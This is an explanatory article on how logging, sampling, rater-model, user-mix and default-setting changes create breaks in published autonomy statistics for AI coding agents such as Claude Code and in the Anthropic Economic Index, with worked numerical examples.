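# Breaks in AI agent autonomy trends caused by product and model changes

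## What an autonomy trend records and what counts as a break

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model and a set of tools to write and change software for a person. The model picks a step, such as opening a file or running a command, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. Companies that sell coding agents log this activity, and some publish figures from the logs on how independently their agents work. An autonomy series is a measurement of this kind repeated daily, weekly or monthly on one product.

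An autonomy trend can rise because people give more work to the agent, or jump because an engineer changed how the software writes its logs. The two can look identical on a chart, and telling them apart starts with knowing what goes into the log.

### From a request to a line on a chart

Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the company's Claude models. In one example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The whole sequence is one turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session is a run of turns that the product logs as one piece of work with one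 user. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average.

A user may be supervising the agent even during a long turn. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval. In Manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before it edits files or runs shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), and the user accepts or refuses. Other modes drop some or all of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) checks most actions in the user's place, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in this mode. Users can also halt the agent with the escape key, or type a correction that the agent takes in without ending the turn.

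Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a version of the log that customers can export. Claude Code writes one entry when the user submits a prompt and another when a tool finishes. Each entry has a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the prompt. The tool entry also records where the permission came from, such as a saved configuration or the user.

A turn's duration is its end time minus its start time. The 99.9th percentile is the duration that 999 in every 1,000 turns fall below. The auto-approve share is the fraction of sessions in which the agent acts without a human approving each action. The interrupt rate is how often users stop the agent while it is working, per turn or per thousand tool calls.

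Each of these operations involves a decision. SyFI, a project at the University of Washington, computes response times from agent logs in its Trace Atlas, including the time an agent waits for tools but not the time it waits for the human. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, adds one to the number of minutes between a turn's start and end, so no turn can be recorded as shorter than a minute. The median it reports for Claude Code is one minute, the lowest value the formula allows, and the 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes. For the same product, Anthropic reports a median of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile that peaked at a little over 45 minutes. Different customers and different months may account for much of that gap, but a company that switched from one formula to the other halfway through a series would see a jump caused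 by the formula alone.

Even the start of a turn can be doubtful. Some users have one agent start and instruct others, and a limitation noted in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) is that the machine-written messages may look just like messages a person typed. (A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user in that analysis turned up no obvious errors, so the problem was probably small there.)

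### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which outside developers use to build their own products on Claude. Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual tool calls from the API but could not reliably link them into sessions. It could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, and the figures on duration, approval and interruption all come from those sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude assigned the labels that required judgement, such as task complexity. A model used this way is called a rater model.

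The headline series is the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, as a seven-day rolling average. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, a climb that Anthropic describes as smooth across model releases, then declined somewhat from mid-January. This near-doubling describes only the longest turns, about one in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over these months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic reasonably focuses on the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses.

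The approval and interruption figures are grouped by user experience, not by date. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation for why both rise is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, readers can infer little about distrust from a rising interrupt rate without also looking at the auto-approve share.

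Anthropic also found that its own employees intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December, down from 5.4 in August, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy" for autonomy and gives its reasons. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts so that work can go on in parallel, also shorten the turn. Faster output does too, and a fast mode for the model Claude Opus 4.6 produced output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. Suppose a 40-minute turn consists of 30 minutes generating text and 10 minutes waiting for tests. At 2.5 times the output speed, it lasts 22 minutes, even though the user has granted the same amount of freedom. The published number combines these effects with those of more ambitious tasks, which lengthen turns, and a fast-growing user base, which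 keeps changing whose turns are in the data.

This caution reflects Anthropic's view that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users change how they supervise. The product sets the starting point. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval with experience may just be people configuring the tool to their liking. On this view, a redesigned menu can change autonomy itself as well as how it is measured.

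### Changes in the record, in behaviour and in the users

A measurement break occurs when a series changes because the software records behaviour differently, although the behaviour itself stays the same. For example, Claude Code's exported logs can label a request with the name of the outside server whose tool result it used. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code put the label on every request that followed a call to such a server, including requests that did not use the result. The fix removed the surplus labels without any drop in the use of outside tools. Anthropic tells customers that dashboards built on the label will "show a step down" after the upgrade. The label feeds counts of cost and tokens, not an autonomy series, but an autonomy series can break in the same way.

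A behaviour break occurs when a product or model change alters what users or agents do, and the log records the new behaviour correctly.

The average can also move because the mix of users changes, even if each person uses the product as before and the log is accurate. Anthropic offers this as one hypothesis for the decline after mid-January, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, also linked the dip to the doubling. The doubling could have produced a decline. If newcomers brought as many turns as the existing users and none of those turns were long, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th. But this may not be what happened. Anthropic also suggests that people came back from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work, and it thinks a combination of causes is most likely.

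A hypothetical product logs 1,000 sessions a week. In 300 of them, the agent acts without a human approving each action, so the auto-approve share is 30%. One Monday, the share rises to 40%.

Suppose first that an engineer changed the logging. In 100 sessions a week, the agent only reads files, which never requires permission. The log used to class these sessions as supervised and now classes them as auto-approved, but neither the users nor the agent have changed what they do. Anyone who wants the trend to describe actual behaviour should subtract the ten points, because otherwise the chart shows an increase in independence that didn't happen.

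Now suppose instead that the company made "no approval" the default, and that in 100 sessions a week, people who would have approved each action don't change it. The chart looks the same, but this time the agent really does act without approval in 400 sessions. Subtracting the ten points would make the chart show 30% when the true figure is 40%, and a safety team relying on it would underestimate how much goes unreviewed.

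The same ten points pose a different problem for someone who wants to know whether users trust the agent more. People chose to work without approvals in 300 sessions, but in the other 100 they just accepted the product's new setting. Those 100 sessions are real, but they should be separated out of a trend meant to show trust. The separation is never quite clean, since a person who notices the new setting and keeps it has made a choice of sorts.

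A change in the mix of users can also move this number, even when logging and settings stay the same. Suppose the original 300 came from 500 newcomer sessions at 20% and 500 experienced-user sessions at 40%, rates close to those Anthropic found. Adding 1,000 newcomer sessions at the same 20% lowers the share to 500 in 2,000, or 25%. The share did fall for the product as a whole, but the drop could mislead readers into thinking that individual users changed their habits.

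Official statisticians have long drawn the first of these distinctions. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) discusses a British travel survey that moved from paper forms to tablets. If the tablets raise the recorded spending of overseas visitors, perhaps because people can see the questions in their own language, the extra spending is not real, and a comparison across the switch needs an adjustment. *Breaks explanation*, a note from the Dutch central bank (DNB), includes changes in the reporting population among the causes of breaks, which DNB removes from its adjusted tables. A bank that begins to report already had customers, so its arrival changes the record, whereas a programmer who signs up for Claude Code adds use that didn't exist before. The closer equivalent for agents would be a company that starts counting desktop-app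 sessions in a series that had covered only the terminal.

### The shapes of a break

For a change with a known date, the simplest useful description is a straight line with a step in it:

y_t = a + b·t + d·S_t + e_t

Here t is the number of periods, say weeks, since the start of the series, and y_t is the value in week t, for example the 99.9th-percentile turn duration in minutes. The constant a is the level at week 0, and the slope b is the amount the existing trend adds each week. S_t is 0 before the change and 1 from the change onwards, so d is the size of the break, a fixed amount added in every week from that date. The error e_t is the part of week t's value that the line and the step don't explain.

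Anthropic's rise from 25 to 45 minutes took roughly 14 weeks, or about 1.4 minutes a week, so a straight-line version has a = 25 and b = 1.4. If a hypothetical logging change trims five minutes of idle waiting from turns of that length starting in week 10, then d = −5. Ignoring the error term, the series is 37.6 minutes in week 9 and 34.0 in week 10. The series drops by only 3.6 minutes, although the break is 5, because the trend would have added 1.4. By week 14 the series is back up to 39.6, so a reader who compared only weeks 9 and 14 would see modest growth and miss the break.

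A lasting jump like this is a level shift. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini used a level-shift model to estimate that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell 11% after Italy's 2005 smoking ban (*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, 2016).

In a slope change, the series climbs faster or slower after the date than before. Analysts usually model this with a variable that is 0 before the change and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. A single event can cause both a level shift and a slope change. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, studied an Australian rule of January 2014 that ended refills on new prescriptions for a low-dose antipsychotic tablet. They estimated an immediate loss of 3,285 dispensings a month, plus a further 1,397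 for every month that passed. January was therefore 4,682 below the forecast and February 6,079 below.

A pulse is a temporary change, after which the series returns to its old level. The shape of a break depends on the measure as well as the event. In earlier work on bad publicity about statins, a class of heart drugs, Schaffer and colleagues found a pulse in the number of people stopping treatment and a lasting drop in dispensings. A product update could likewise cause a brief burst of interruptions and a permanent rise in the auto-approve share.

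A gradual ramp takes several periods to reach its new level and then stays there. (Schaffer and colleagues use "ramp" for a slope change, which has no such end point.) Software changes often produce gradual ramps because people update on different days. In a firm whose staff upgrade over a month, the labelling fix described above would show up as a month-long slide. One way to model this is to set S_t to the share of users on the new version, a value between 0 and 1. Another is to make each week's further movement a fixed fraction of the previous week's. If the first movement is 2 minutes and the fraction is one half, the total change is 2 minutes after one week, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, approaching 4.

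Smoothing also makes sudden changes look gradual. In a seven-day rolling average, a sudden drop of seven minutes appears as a decline of one minute a day for a week. Anthropic's duration chart uses this kind of average, so even a sudden break would look gradual on it.

None of these shapes identifies the kind of break. A d of −5 could mean that the log has begun to leave out idle time or that users have begun to stop the agent sooner. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that a change in recording can bias the result, particularly when it coincides with the event under study. This can easily happen in software, because one update can contain both a new feature and new logging code. S_t then goes from 0 to 1 for both on the same day, and the regression returns a single d for their combined effect.

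## Changes in logging, sampling and classification

To produce a figure such as "45% of conversations are automated", software records events and groups them into sessions, another program samples the sessions, a rater model labels the sample, and analysts calculate a percentage from the labels. A change at any of these steps can cause a measurement break.

The main public example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Since early 2025 it has tracked how often people delegate a task entirely to Claude. Over that period Anthropic has changed the sampling, the rater model and the range of products covered, often disclosing this only in footnotes.

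### What the software records

The labelling fix in Claude Code version 2.1.222 altered a count by changing what the product logged. Outside researchers have even less control over what they can count. To find coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they depend on traces that the agents leave. One trace is a co-author tag, a line in the description of a saved change that names the agent as co-author. Another is a configuration file with settings or instructions for the agent. Anthropic cites a count of this kind, which covered 128,000 public projects and found agent activity in an estimated 16–23% of them at the end of October 2025. Anthropic thinks the method probably undercounts. A project that uses an agent but has no tags or configuration file looks the same as one that doesn't use an agent.

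The measured share of projects using agents is roughly the true share multiplied by the fraction of those projects that leave a trace. If 40% of projects use an agent and half of them leave a trace, researchers find 20%. If an update to a popular tool then adds an identifying tag by default and raises the fraction leaving a trace to 80%, researchers find 32%. Their chart shows adoption growing by 60%, although actual use stayed at 40% of projects.

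Anthropic also writes that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. This claim is based on a follow-up with the same method, which found rates more than twice as high among projects created after the first count. People who start a project in 2026 may well use agents more than people who maintain older code, so the rate among the original 128,000 projects could have changed by much less.

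Hours are also easy to misread. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but these are hours in which the agent was running, whether or not anyone was at the keyboard. (Local logs can change too: Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning text in them in early 2026, which matters to anyone who measures that text.)

### How records become sessions

The Economic Index counts whole conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. On the API, it counts individual prompt-response pairs, because requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. Some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer exchange, as Anthropic (2026) notes in *Economic primitives*, the January edition of the Index.

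Anthropic does not link API requests into conversations, so a rater model has to label each exchange without seeing the rest. If a user asks for code, rejects the first version and refines it over five more messages, a model that reads the whole conversation will probably label it collaborative. Given only the fourth message and its reply, the same model might well label it as an instruction that Claude carried out. In November 2025, 64% of API records were "directive", Anthropic's term for a task that Claude completes with minimal back-and-forth, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations. Much of that gap is probably real, since a lot of API traffic comes from automated programs. But if Anthropic found a way to link API requests into conversations, the directive share would probably drop suddenly, even if usage stayed the same.

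The choice of unit also determines how much weight a job gets. According to the March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, each of which gets its own task label. If a programmer moves a job from Claude.ai to Claude Code and the job takes 40 calls, the Claude.ai data lose one conversation and the API data gain up to 40 records.

Anthropic's June 2026 study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers the terminal, Claude.ai and the desktop app. It leaves out Claude Code inside other companies' code editors, use through software development kits (toolkits for building the agent into other programs), and headless mode, in which a person or script runs a single prompt without opening an interactive session. Anthropic excluded these because much of this use is programmatic and because, even when a person is present, the company can't follow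 the session from end to end. The exclusions are sensible for a study of how people work with an agent, but Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and it is probably the least supervised share.

Excluding headless sessions can reverse a trend. The hypothetical product has 1,000 sessions a week, of which 300 are auto-approved. If users convert 100 of those 300 into scheduled headless jobs, the auto-approve share of interactive sessions falls from 30% to 22% (200 of 900), although nobody has started to approve more actions by hand.

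*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, "interactive" AI agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. If "interactive" means the same thing as in the Claude Code study, the ratio for all agents is higher, and it could rise further without any change in the published ratio.

### Which sessions enter the sample

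Before June 2026, each edition of the Index drew on a seven-day sample. The January edition used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025, and the March edition used samples of the same size from 5 to 12 February 2026.

Anthropic made three main changes in the June 2026 edition of the Index, *Cadences*. A new system samples some conversations every day, which allows hourly analysis, although the published data are monthly. A new classifier labels what each conversation produced. The edition also reports chat together with Cowork, a newer Anthropic product in which Claude can work through long tasks. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update.

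In a sample of a million conversations, the margin of error on a 45% share is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but a seven-day sample may still fall in an unusual week. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic reports that the drop was 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and 5 points where they weren't. The February week also overlapped with the company's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. A week in mid-April would have overrepresented tax questions, which were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

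Continuous sampling deals with much of this, but switching to it can itself shift a series slightly. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Both earlier samples ran from Thursday to Thursday, so they had the same mix of days, but May 2026 had ten weekend days and June had eight. If people had the same number of conversations every day, the calendar alone would lower average personal use from 39.8% in May to 39.0% in June. Anthropic doesn't report how much automation changes at weekends, but an effect even half this size would be several times the margin of error.

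The new classifier is the least disruptive of the three changes because it adds a label without changing the definition of automation. It also makes comparisons between products more informative, because analysts can hold the type of output constant. Anthropic rates autonomy (how much Claude decides on its own) from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth on chat and Cowork but a single prompt on Claude Code. The gap is still 0.26 points when both groups use Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, so the stronger models common on Claude Code explain only part of it.

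With differences this large, a company can change its average just by changing which products it pools. According to *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary of the March edition, the average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. Adding Claude Code sessions until they made up 8% of the pool would raise the average by about the same amount (0.08 × 0.37 ≈ 0.03), even if no user gave Claude more freedom.

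Adding Cowork conversations to the chat data could have a similar effect on the automation share. In a hypothetical example where the share is 44% in chat and 70% in Cowork, and Cowork supplies a tenth of the conversations, the combined share is 46.6%. The 2.6-point rise over chat alone is a measurement break. If Cowork then grows to a fifth of the conversations, the combined share rises to 49.2%, and this second rise reflects a real change in which products people use.

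### How a new rater model moves a rate

Rater models make mistakes, and a new model makes different ones. Two numbers describe the mistakes on a yes-or-no label such as "automated". Sensitivity is the fraction of truly automated conversations that the rater labels as automated. Specificity is the fraction of all other conversations that it correctly labels as not automated. If p is the true automated share, then:

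observed = p·sensitivity + (1 − p)·(1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct detections, and the second is the false alarms.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations are truly automated, a true rate of 30%. The old rater has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly flags 270 of the 300 and wrongly flags 35 of the other 700, for a reported rate of 30.5%. Its replacement has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly flags 285 and wrongly flags 70, for a reported rate of 35.5%. The reported rate rises by five points on the same conversations, with 1.5 points coming from catching more real cases and 3.5 from extra false alarms.

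A routine quality check could easily miss this because the two raters look about equally good: the old one labels 93.5% of conversations correctly and the new one 91.5%. The old rater's estimate is close to the true 30% because its 30 misses and 35 false alarms nearly cancel out.

Errors also make trends look flatter. When the true rate p rises by one point, the reported rate rises by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 points for both of these raters. A true increase from 30% to 40% therefore appears as an increase of 8.5 points, or 6 points with a rater whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

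Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new rater, the formula gives (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30, which is the true share. But the error rates are hard to measure. In its Claude Code study, Anthropic checked labels from the model Sonnet 4.6 against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That figure is the share of positive labels that are correct, which in the example above would be 89% for the old rater and 80% for the new one. The formula requires the share of true cases that the rater finds. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the truth. Scoring the same sessions with both raters shows how much their results differ, but not which rater is closer to the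 truth.

The instructions given to the rater can also affect the autonomy score. While developing the labels for the January edition, Anthropic tested prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning made the score substantially more accurate. Adding it partway through a series could have shifted the score even with the same model. The autonomy score is also not interchangeable with the automation label. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is high in automation because Claude does the whole job, but low in autonomy because there is little to decide.

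Revising a list of categories can have the same effect as changing the rater. The Index sorts conversations using O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 35% in February 2026. Yet Anthropic writes in the March edition that coding was moving away from Claude.ai and that the category's share had fallen by 18% since August, which would take it from 37% to about 30%. The mismatch probably comes from a change in the occupation codes. Anthropic writes in its footnotes that the 35% uses the 2019 version, while earlier editions used the 2010 version.

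### How labels become a percentage

Even with identical labels, analysts can get different results, for example because some count conversations and others count people. Suppose one person has 200 sessions, 60% of them automated, and another has 10 sessions, 20% of them automated. The automation share is 58% across all sessions, but the average of the two people's shares is 40%. For the survey in its June edition, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent and dropped anyone with fewer than five. That suits a study of how individuals' habits relate to their opinions, but it gives heavy users much less weight than in the earlier editions, so the survey's automation shares don't belong on the same trend line as the older ones.

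A category's share also depends on which records are included in the total. The January edition gives the computer and mathematical share of Claude.ai conversations in November as 34% in one chapter and 36% in another. For the API, the two figures are 46% and 52%. Other categories differ by similar proportions, which is consistent with the second calculation excluding some unclassified records from the total.

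Minimum-count cut-offs can affect results far more than either of these. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. For privacy reasons, it used only tasks that appeared at least 15 times. In a later sample of a million conversations, much rarer tasks reached that count, so keeping the same cut-off would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points, which Anthropic calls "a mechanical increase". It chose a cut-off of 200, which reproduces the old result. An autonomy series that includes only tasks above a fixed count would also change with sample size whenever rare tasks are more or less automated than common ones.

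### Reversals in the automation share on Claude.ai

The Index counts a conversation as automated if it is directive or a feedback loop, in which the user has Claude do a task and gives feedback as needed. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude, or asks Claude to check their work. A few conversations fit neither group.

| Sample | Rater model | Automated | Augmented | Directive |
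|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| August 2025, relabelled | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | – | – |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | – | 44% | 53% | – |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested that better models got more right on the first attempt, that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, or that the user base had changed. According to a footnote, the rater had also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 for the March 2025 sample to Sonnet 4. Relabelling the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7 reduced automation from 49% to 45%. If January's labels are comparable with those of Sonnet 3.7, half of the eight-point rise since January came from the new rater. Directive use still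 rose significantly with the older rater, so the direction of the trend looks reliable, but automation may not have overtaken augmentation. At 45%, automation would be ahead only if more than 10% of conversations fitted neither group, and with Sonnet 4 only 3.9% did.

In November, collaborative use again exceeded automation. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and memory across conversations, may have encouraged this. It concludes that the underlying trend is still towards automation, but that the August spike made it look faster than it was.

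The change of rater is a simpler explanation for at least part of the spike. Automation fell by four points between August and November, the same as the gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on the August data, and Anthropic had changed raters again, to Sonnet 4.5. The whole fall is real if Sonnet 4.5 labels conversations the way Sonnet 4 did, but automation didn't fall at all if it labels them the way Sonnet 3.7 did. Anthropic notes that the effects of changing raters "tend to be modest", but even a modest effect of four points would account for the whole fall. The January edition doesn't include a relabelling like the one for August.

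Both editions report that the shift appeared across many occupations. Appel and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine changes in behaviour, and it is good evidence that a different mix of tasks wasn't responsible. But it does little to rule out a change in the rater, because a model with a looser standard for "automated" would also raise the share in every occupation.

Directive use fell by seven points while automation as a whole fell by four, so feedback loops must have risen by about three, from 10% to 13%. These changes in the smaller categories are another reason for caution, because two raters could easily disagree about how much back-and-forth counts as minimal, which determines whether a conversation is directive or a feedback loop.

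The February change is smaller still. The 44% and 53% figures come from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5*. Anthropic describes a slight increase in augmentation, from small rises in learning and in requests to check work. The main text of the March edition doesn't name the rater, and a change of rater could easily produce a one-point move.

The fall in automation is also slightly puzzling, because two known changes should have pushed automation up. First, some coding work moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 Claude.ai conversations, 450 of them automated, losing 100 coding conversations would lower the automated share from 45% to 43% if 60 of the 100 were automated, but raise it to 47% if only 30 were. Anthropic describes the departing work as mostly augmentative, which implies a rise. Second, many new users joined. In the February data, 38% of conversations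 by people who had joined within the past six months were directive, compared with 29% for longer-standing users, so more newcomers should also mean more automation. Anthropic doesn't identify what outweighed these two effects.

People did move, so the migration isn't a measurement break. But the Claude.ai share doesn't measure how people use Claude in general. A programmer who moves delegated jobs to Claude Code and keeps Claude.ai for questions lowers the Claude.ai automation share, even if they are delegating more than ever.

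The biggest open question is why automation fell in the API data. It was 77% in August 2025 and about three quarters in November, then "decreased sharply" in February. Anthropic says in the same edition that coding was moving to more automated workflows on the API, which ought to have kept the share high. The growth of Claude Code may be responsible, since by February it supplied a large share of the API sample. A call from the middle of a coding session can contain a failed test or a correction from the user, and a rater model might label it as collaboration. Programmers using Claude Code may also actually collaborate with Claude more than other API customers' software does. Separate figures for Claude Code and the rest of the API would show whether automation also fell outside Claude Code. Relabelling whole Claude Code sessions would show how much of the measured collaboration comes from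 splitting them into single calls.

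## Interface redesigns and new default modes

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default mode for Claude Code subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks actions in the user's place, so many sessions that would have stopped for a person's approval ran without it. This is a behaviour break that would appear in an accurate log. The size of the change depends on how many people accepted the new setting, and its direction depends on whether a classifier's approval counts as supervision.

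### How a new default moves an average

Some sessions start in whatever mode the product sets. In others, the user or an administrator has chosen the mode, and a new default leaves them alone. If f is the share of sessions that follow the default, m_old is their average under the old default and m_new is their average under the new one, then:

step = f × (m_new − m_old)

When a product's default mode changes, sessions in which the user chose a mode contribute the same amount to the auto-approve share before and after, so only sessions that follow the default affect the change. Suppose 70% of sessions follow the default, and their auto-approve share is 10% in Manual mode and 90% in auto mode. Switching the default from Manual to auto then raises the share for the whole product by 0.7 × 80 = 56 percentage points. The same formula applies to other defaults, such as the model's reasoning effort,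 which Anthropic set to medium for some subscribers in March 2026.

The value of m_old is hard to find because some actions in Manual mode can run without human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, through which an agent can run almost anything. If 40% of default-following sessions already ran without a human approving each action, the step in the example shrinks from 56 points to 35. The share of users with such rules was also growing by about five points every five weeks, so the auto-approve share would probably have risen that summer even under the old default.

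The formula works for averages and shares but not for percentiles, which include Anthropic's headline series on turn duration. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts over 45 minutes. Most of those turns may come from people who switched approvals off long ago, whom the new default doesn't affect. If default followers account for 70% of turns, and the share of their turns over 45 minutes doubles from 0.02% to 0.04%, the overall share rises only from 0.1% to 0.114%. The 99.9th percentile would probably rise slightly, even if the auto-approve share jumped.

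### The rollout of auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. The dates below come from *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) and the August announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan, switched on with a command-line option |
| 16 April | Option no longer needed; Max subscribers get access with the model Opus 4.7 |
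| 27 May | Claude Code stops asking for consent before first use |
| 10 July | General availability |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team |
| 26 August | Permission prompts for shell commands offer a one-keystroke switch to auto mode |
| 25 September | Default for interactive sessions run through other companies' cloud services |
| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
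| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

In August, auto mode was still opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code through the API, and Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. The changelog entry of 28 September lists auto mode as the default for "every plan and provider", which includes Enterprise. But on 22 October, Anthropic added a note to its August announcement that Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations. These statements are consistent if the note refers to Claude apps, which are its main subject, and the changelog entry covers only the terminal and the code editor VS Code. If so, Enterprise users of those two interfaces got the new default on 28 September, six weeks after other subscribers, which makes them a possible comparison group.

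Even for Pro, Max and Team, a chart is unlikely to show a single sharp jump on 14 August. People had been choosing auto mode since March, so many of its keenest users had already switched. The new default also didn't apply if a user or administrator had pinned another setting, as Hall reported in *PSA* for the technology site 9to5Mac. Pinned settings make the initial jump smaller, and they can add a gradual rise afterwards as people reinstall the software or drop old settings.

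One-time prompts spread the change out further. Claude Code could ask people who had set a different default whether they wanted to switch. A daily user would see the prompt on the first day, but someone who opens Claude Code twice a month might not see it for weeks. On 28 August, Anthropic changed the timing so that the prompt waits until the user has sent or cleared their draft message. Before that change, pressing Enter to send a message could also answer the prompt, so a few early switches may have been accidental.

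Staged rollouts affect the shape of the trend most. Suppose Pro, Max and Team users account for 60% of a product's sessions, and Enterprise and API users for the other 40%. In both groups, 70% of sessions follow the default, and the difference between the modes is 80 points. The August switch adds 33.6 points and the September switch adds 22.4. If both take effect instantly, the monthly average is above July's by 19.5 points in August, 35.8 in September and 56 in October. The monthly averages show a fairly steady three-month climb instead of two sudden jumps because August contains only 18 days of the new default and September only three days of the Enterprise switch.

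On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some headless (scripted) sessions, mainly those run through other companies' cloud services, and it reversed the change on 16 October. A data series that includes these sessions could show a temporary change lasting about two and a half weeks.

The new default may also distort comparisons between newcomers and experienced users. In Anthropic's February study, the auto-approve share was about twice as high among the most experienced users as among newcomers. Hall thinks auto mode is probably the right default for experienced users, but a default mostly affects people who haven't changed their settings, and many of those are new. If a classifier's approval counts as auto-approval, newcomers could now have the higher share, even if nobody's trust in the agent has changed.

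### The usage figures for the old and new defaults

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which switches off nearly all permission checks. Users can change mode partway through a session, so this figure isn't quite the same as the share of sessions that ran without approvals from beginning to end.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many people click through without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to look harder at plans than at permission prompts.

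An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the approval figure as 93%. The difference between the March and August figures does not establish that rejections more than halved, because the two may cover different sets of dialogs. Both are described as the share of prompts that users accept, but Anthropic gives no period or user group for either. The August figure leaves out plan approvals. If the March figure included them and they made up 11% of all dialogs, approval rates of 97% for permission prompts and 61% for plans would combine to give 93%, with no change in users' behavior.

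The prompts also changed in the meantime. On 16 April, for instance, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from asking about some commands that only read files. This should have lowered the approval rate, since users would have accepted nearly all of those prompts. (If 93 of 100 prompts are approved and 40 of the approved ones disappear, the rate falls to 53 in 60, or 88%.) The two numbers being compared are weak evidence that users had become less careful by August, though that may be true. A figure from after the switch would be even harder to compare, because the remaining prompts would come largely from people who had chosen to keep Manual mode.

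*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three corporate customers, reports that across Claude Code as a whole, Claude now goes nine times as long between interruptions as it did with the old default. The article appeared on 7 August, a week before the default changed, so the auto mode sessions came from people or organisations that had already adopted it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of switching everyone to auto mode.

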